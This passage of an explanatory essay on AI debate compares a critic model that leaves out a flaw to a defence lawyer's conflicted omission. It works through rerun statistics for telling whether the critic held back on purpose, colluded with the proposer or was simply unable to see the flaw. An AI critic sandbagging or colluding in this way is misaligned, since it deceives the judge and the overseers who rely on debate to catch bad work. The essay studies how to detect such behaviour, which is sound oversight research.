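A strategy that a defence lawyer passed over is like an argument that a debater could have used to earn more reward. Sullivan had to connect his lawyers' choice to their loyalty to Carchidi, but an exploration guarantee concerns only the lost reward, so it does not require a motive.

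But Sullivan did not have to show that Carchidi's evidence would have changed the verdict, while a critic that leaves out an argument loses reward only if the judge would have acted on it. A developer should therefore record whether the critic named the flaw and whether the judge's verdict changed.

### Running the debate again

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes an AI agent safer. The critic raises only small objections, and the judge accepts the paper. People later discover that the comparison was unfair, because the agent trained with the old method received half as much training. The developer restores the debate to the moment before the critic first spoke. With the same paper, proposer, judge and word limit, it runs the debate 100 times with the original critic and 100 times with a critic from another developer. The replacement names the flaw in 60 runs and the original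 in 5.

The gap is 55 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.054,

or about five points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A single debate would have shown much less. A critic as good as the replacement would still miss the flaw 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. One omission therefore makes it only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, times as likely that the critic was performing like the original.

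Reruns can also measure the harm that *Strickland* requires defendants to prove. Suppose that the judge rejects the paper in 70% of the debates where the critic names the flaw, and accepts it in all the others. The judge would then reject it in about 42 of the replacement's 100 debates and 3 or 4 of the original's. If a win earns the critic +1 and a loss −1, the average rewards are

replacement: 2 × 0.42 − 1 = −0.16

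original: 2 × 0.035 − 1 = −0.93.

The original critic earns 0.77 less per debate than its replacement. Neither critic wins most of the time, but replacing the original gives the judge a much better chance of rejecting a bad paper.

### Innocent explanations for 5 out of 100

The result shows that the original critic did worse on this flaw, but holding back is only one of several possible explanations.

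| Innocent explanation | What the developer could check |
|---|---|
| The original cannot see the flaw | Whether it can pick the sound version when shown the paper with and without the flaw |
| It prefers a different objection | Whether it wins as often as the replacement by using that objection |
| It has learned that this judge ignores such flaws | Whether it names the flaw before a more capable judge |
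| The two critics are good at finding different flaws | How often the original finds flaws that the replacement misses |

The last explanation matters especially if the developer chose the flaw because the replacement had found it. With any two critics, one will probably find certain flaws more often than the other, so the developer should compare them across many debates, on flaws chosen in advance. Rerunning one debate a hundred times gives a precise comparison, but only for one flaw.

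The developer could also rerun the original critic with a stronger incentive, such as a larger reward for exposing serious flaws. If the critic names the flaw in 55 of 100 runs as soon as it is told about the larger reward, it probably had the ability all along. If it still names the flaw in only 5 runs, it may be unable to find the flaw, or the larger reward may not outweigh whatever leads it to hide the flaw.

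Even strong evidence that the critic held back would not prove collusion. To check for collusion, the developer could also rerun the original critic against an unrelated proposer that defends the same paper. Two low scores would not be reassuring either, since the replacement may share the original's blind spots.

Where the rerun starts matters for the reason Stevens gave. If the original critic has conceded that the comparison was fair, a replacement that takes over halfway must first undo that concession. The developer should restart from the beginning to measure the critic's whole contribution, and from later points to find where the debate went wrong.

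### Finding the omission in time

Mickens's lawyers needed a clerk's mistake to discover the conflict, and Sullivan needed his own lawyer's testimony. A program could instead rerun a random sample of debates. Ten runs of each, rather than 100, would be enough to select large gaps for a closer look. A replacement critic that finds a flaw 60% of the time has about a 1 in 600 chance of finding it no more than once in ten runs, compared with about a 91% chance for the original critic, which finds it 5% of the time. Someone must still check that the replacement's objections are sound.

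A new trial cannot recover lost memories, but a developer can restore a fixed model exactly as it was and show the judge one of the replacement's debates straight away.
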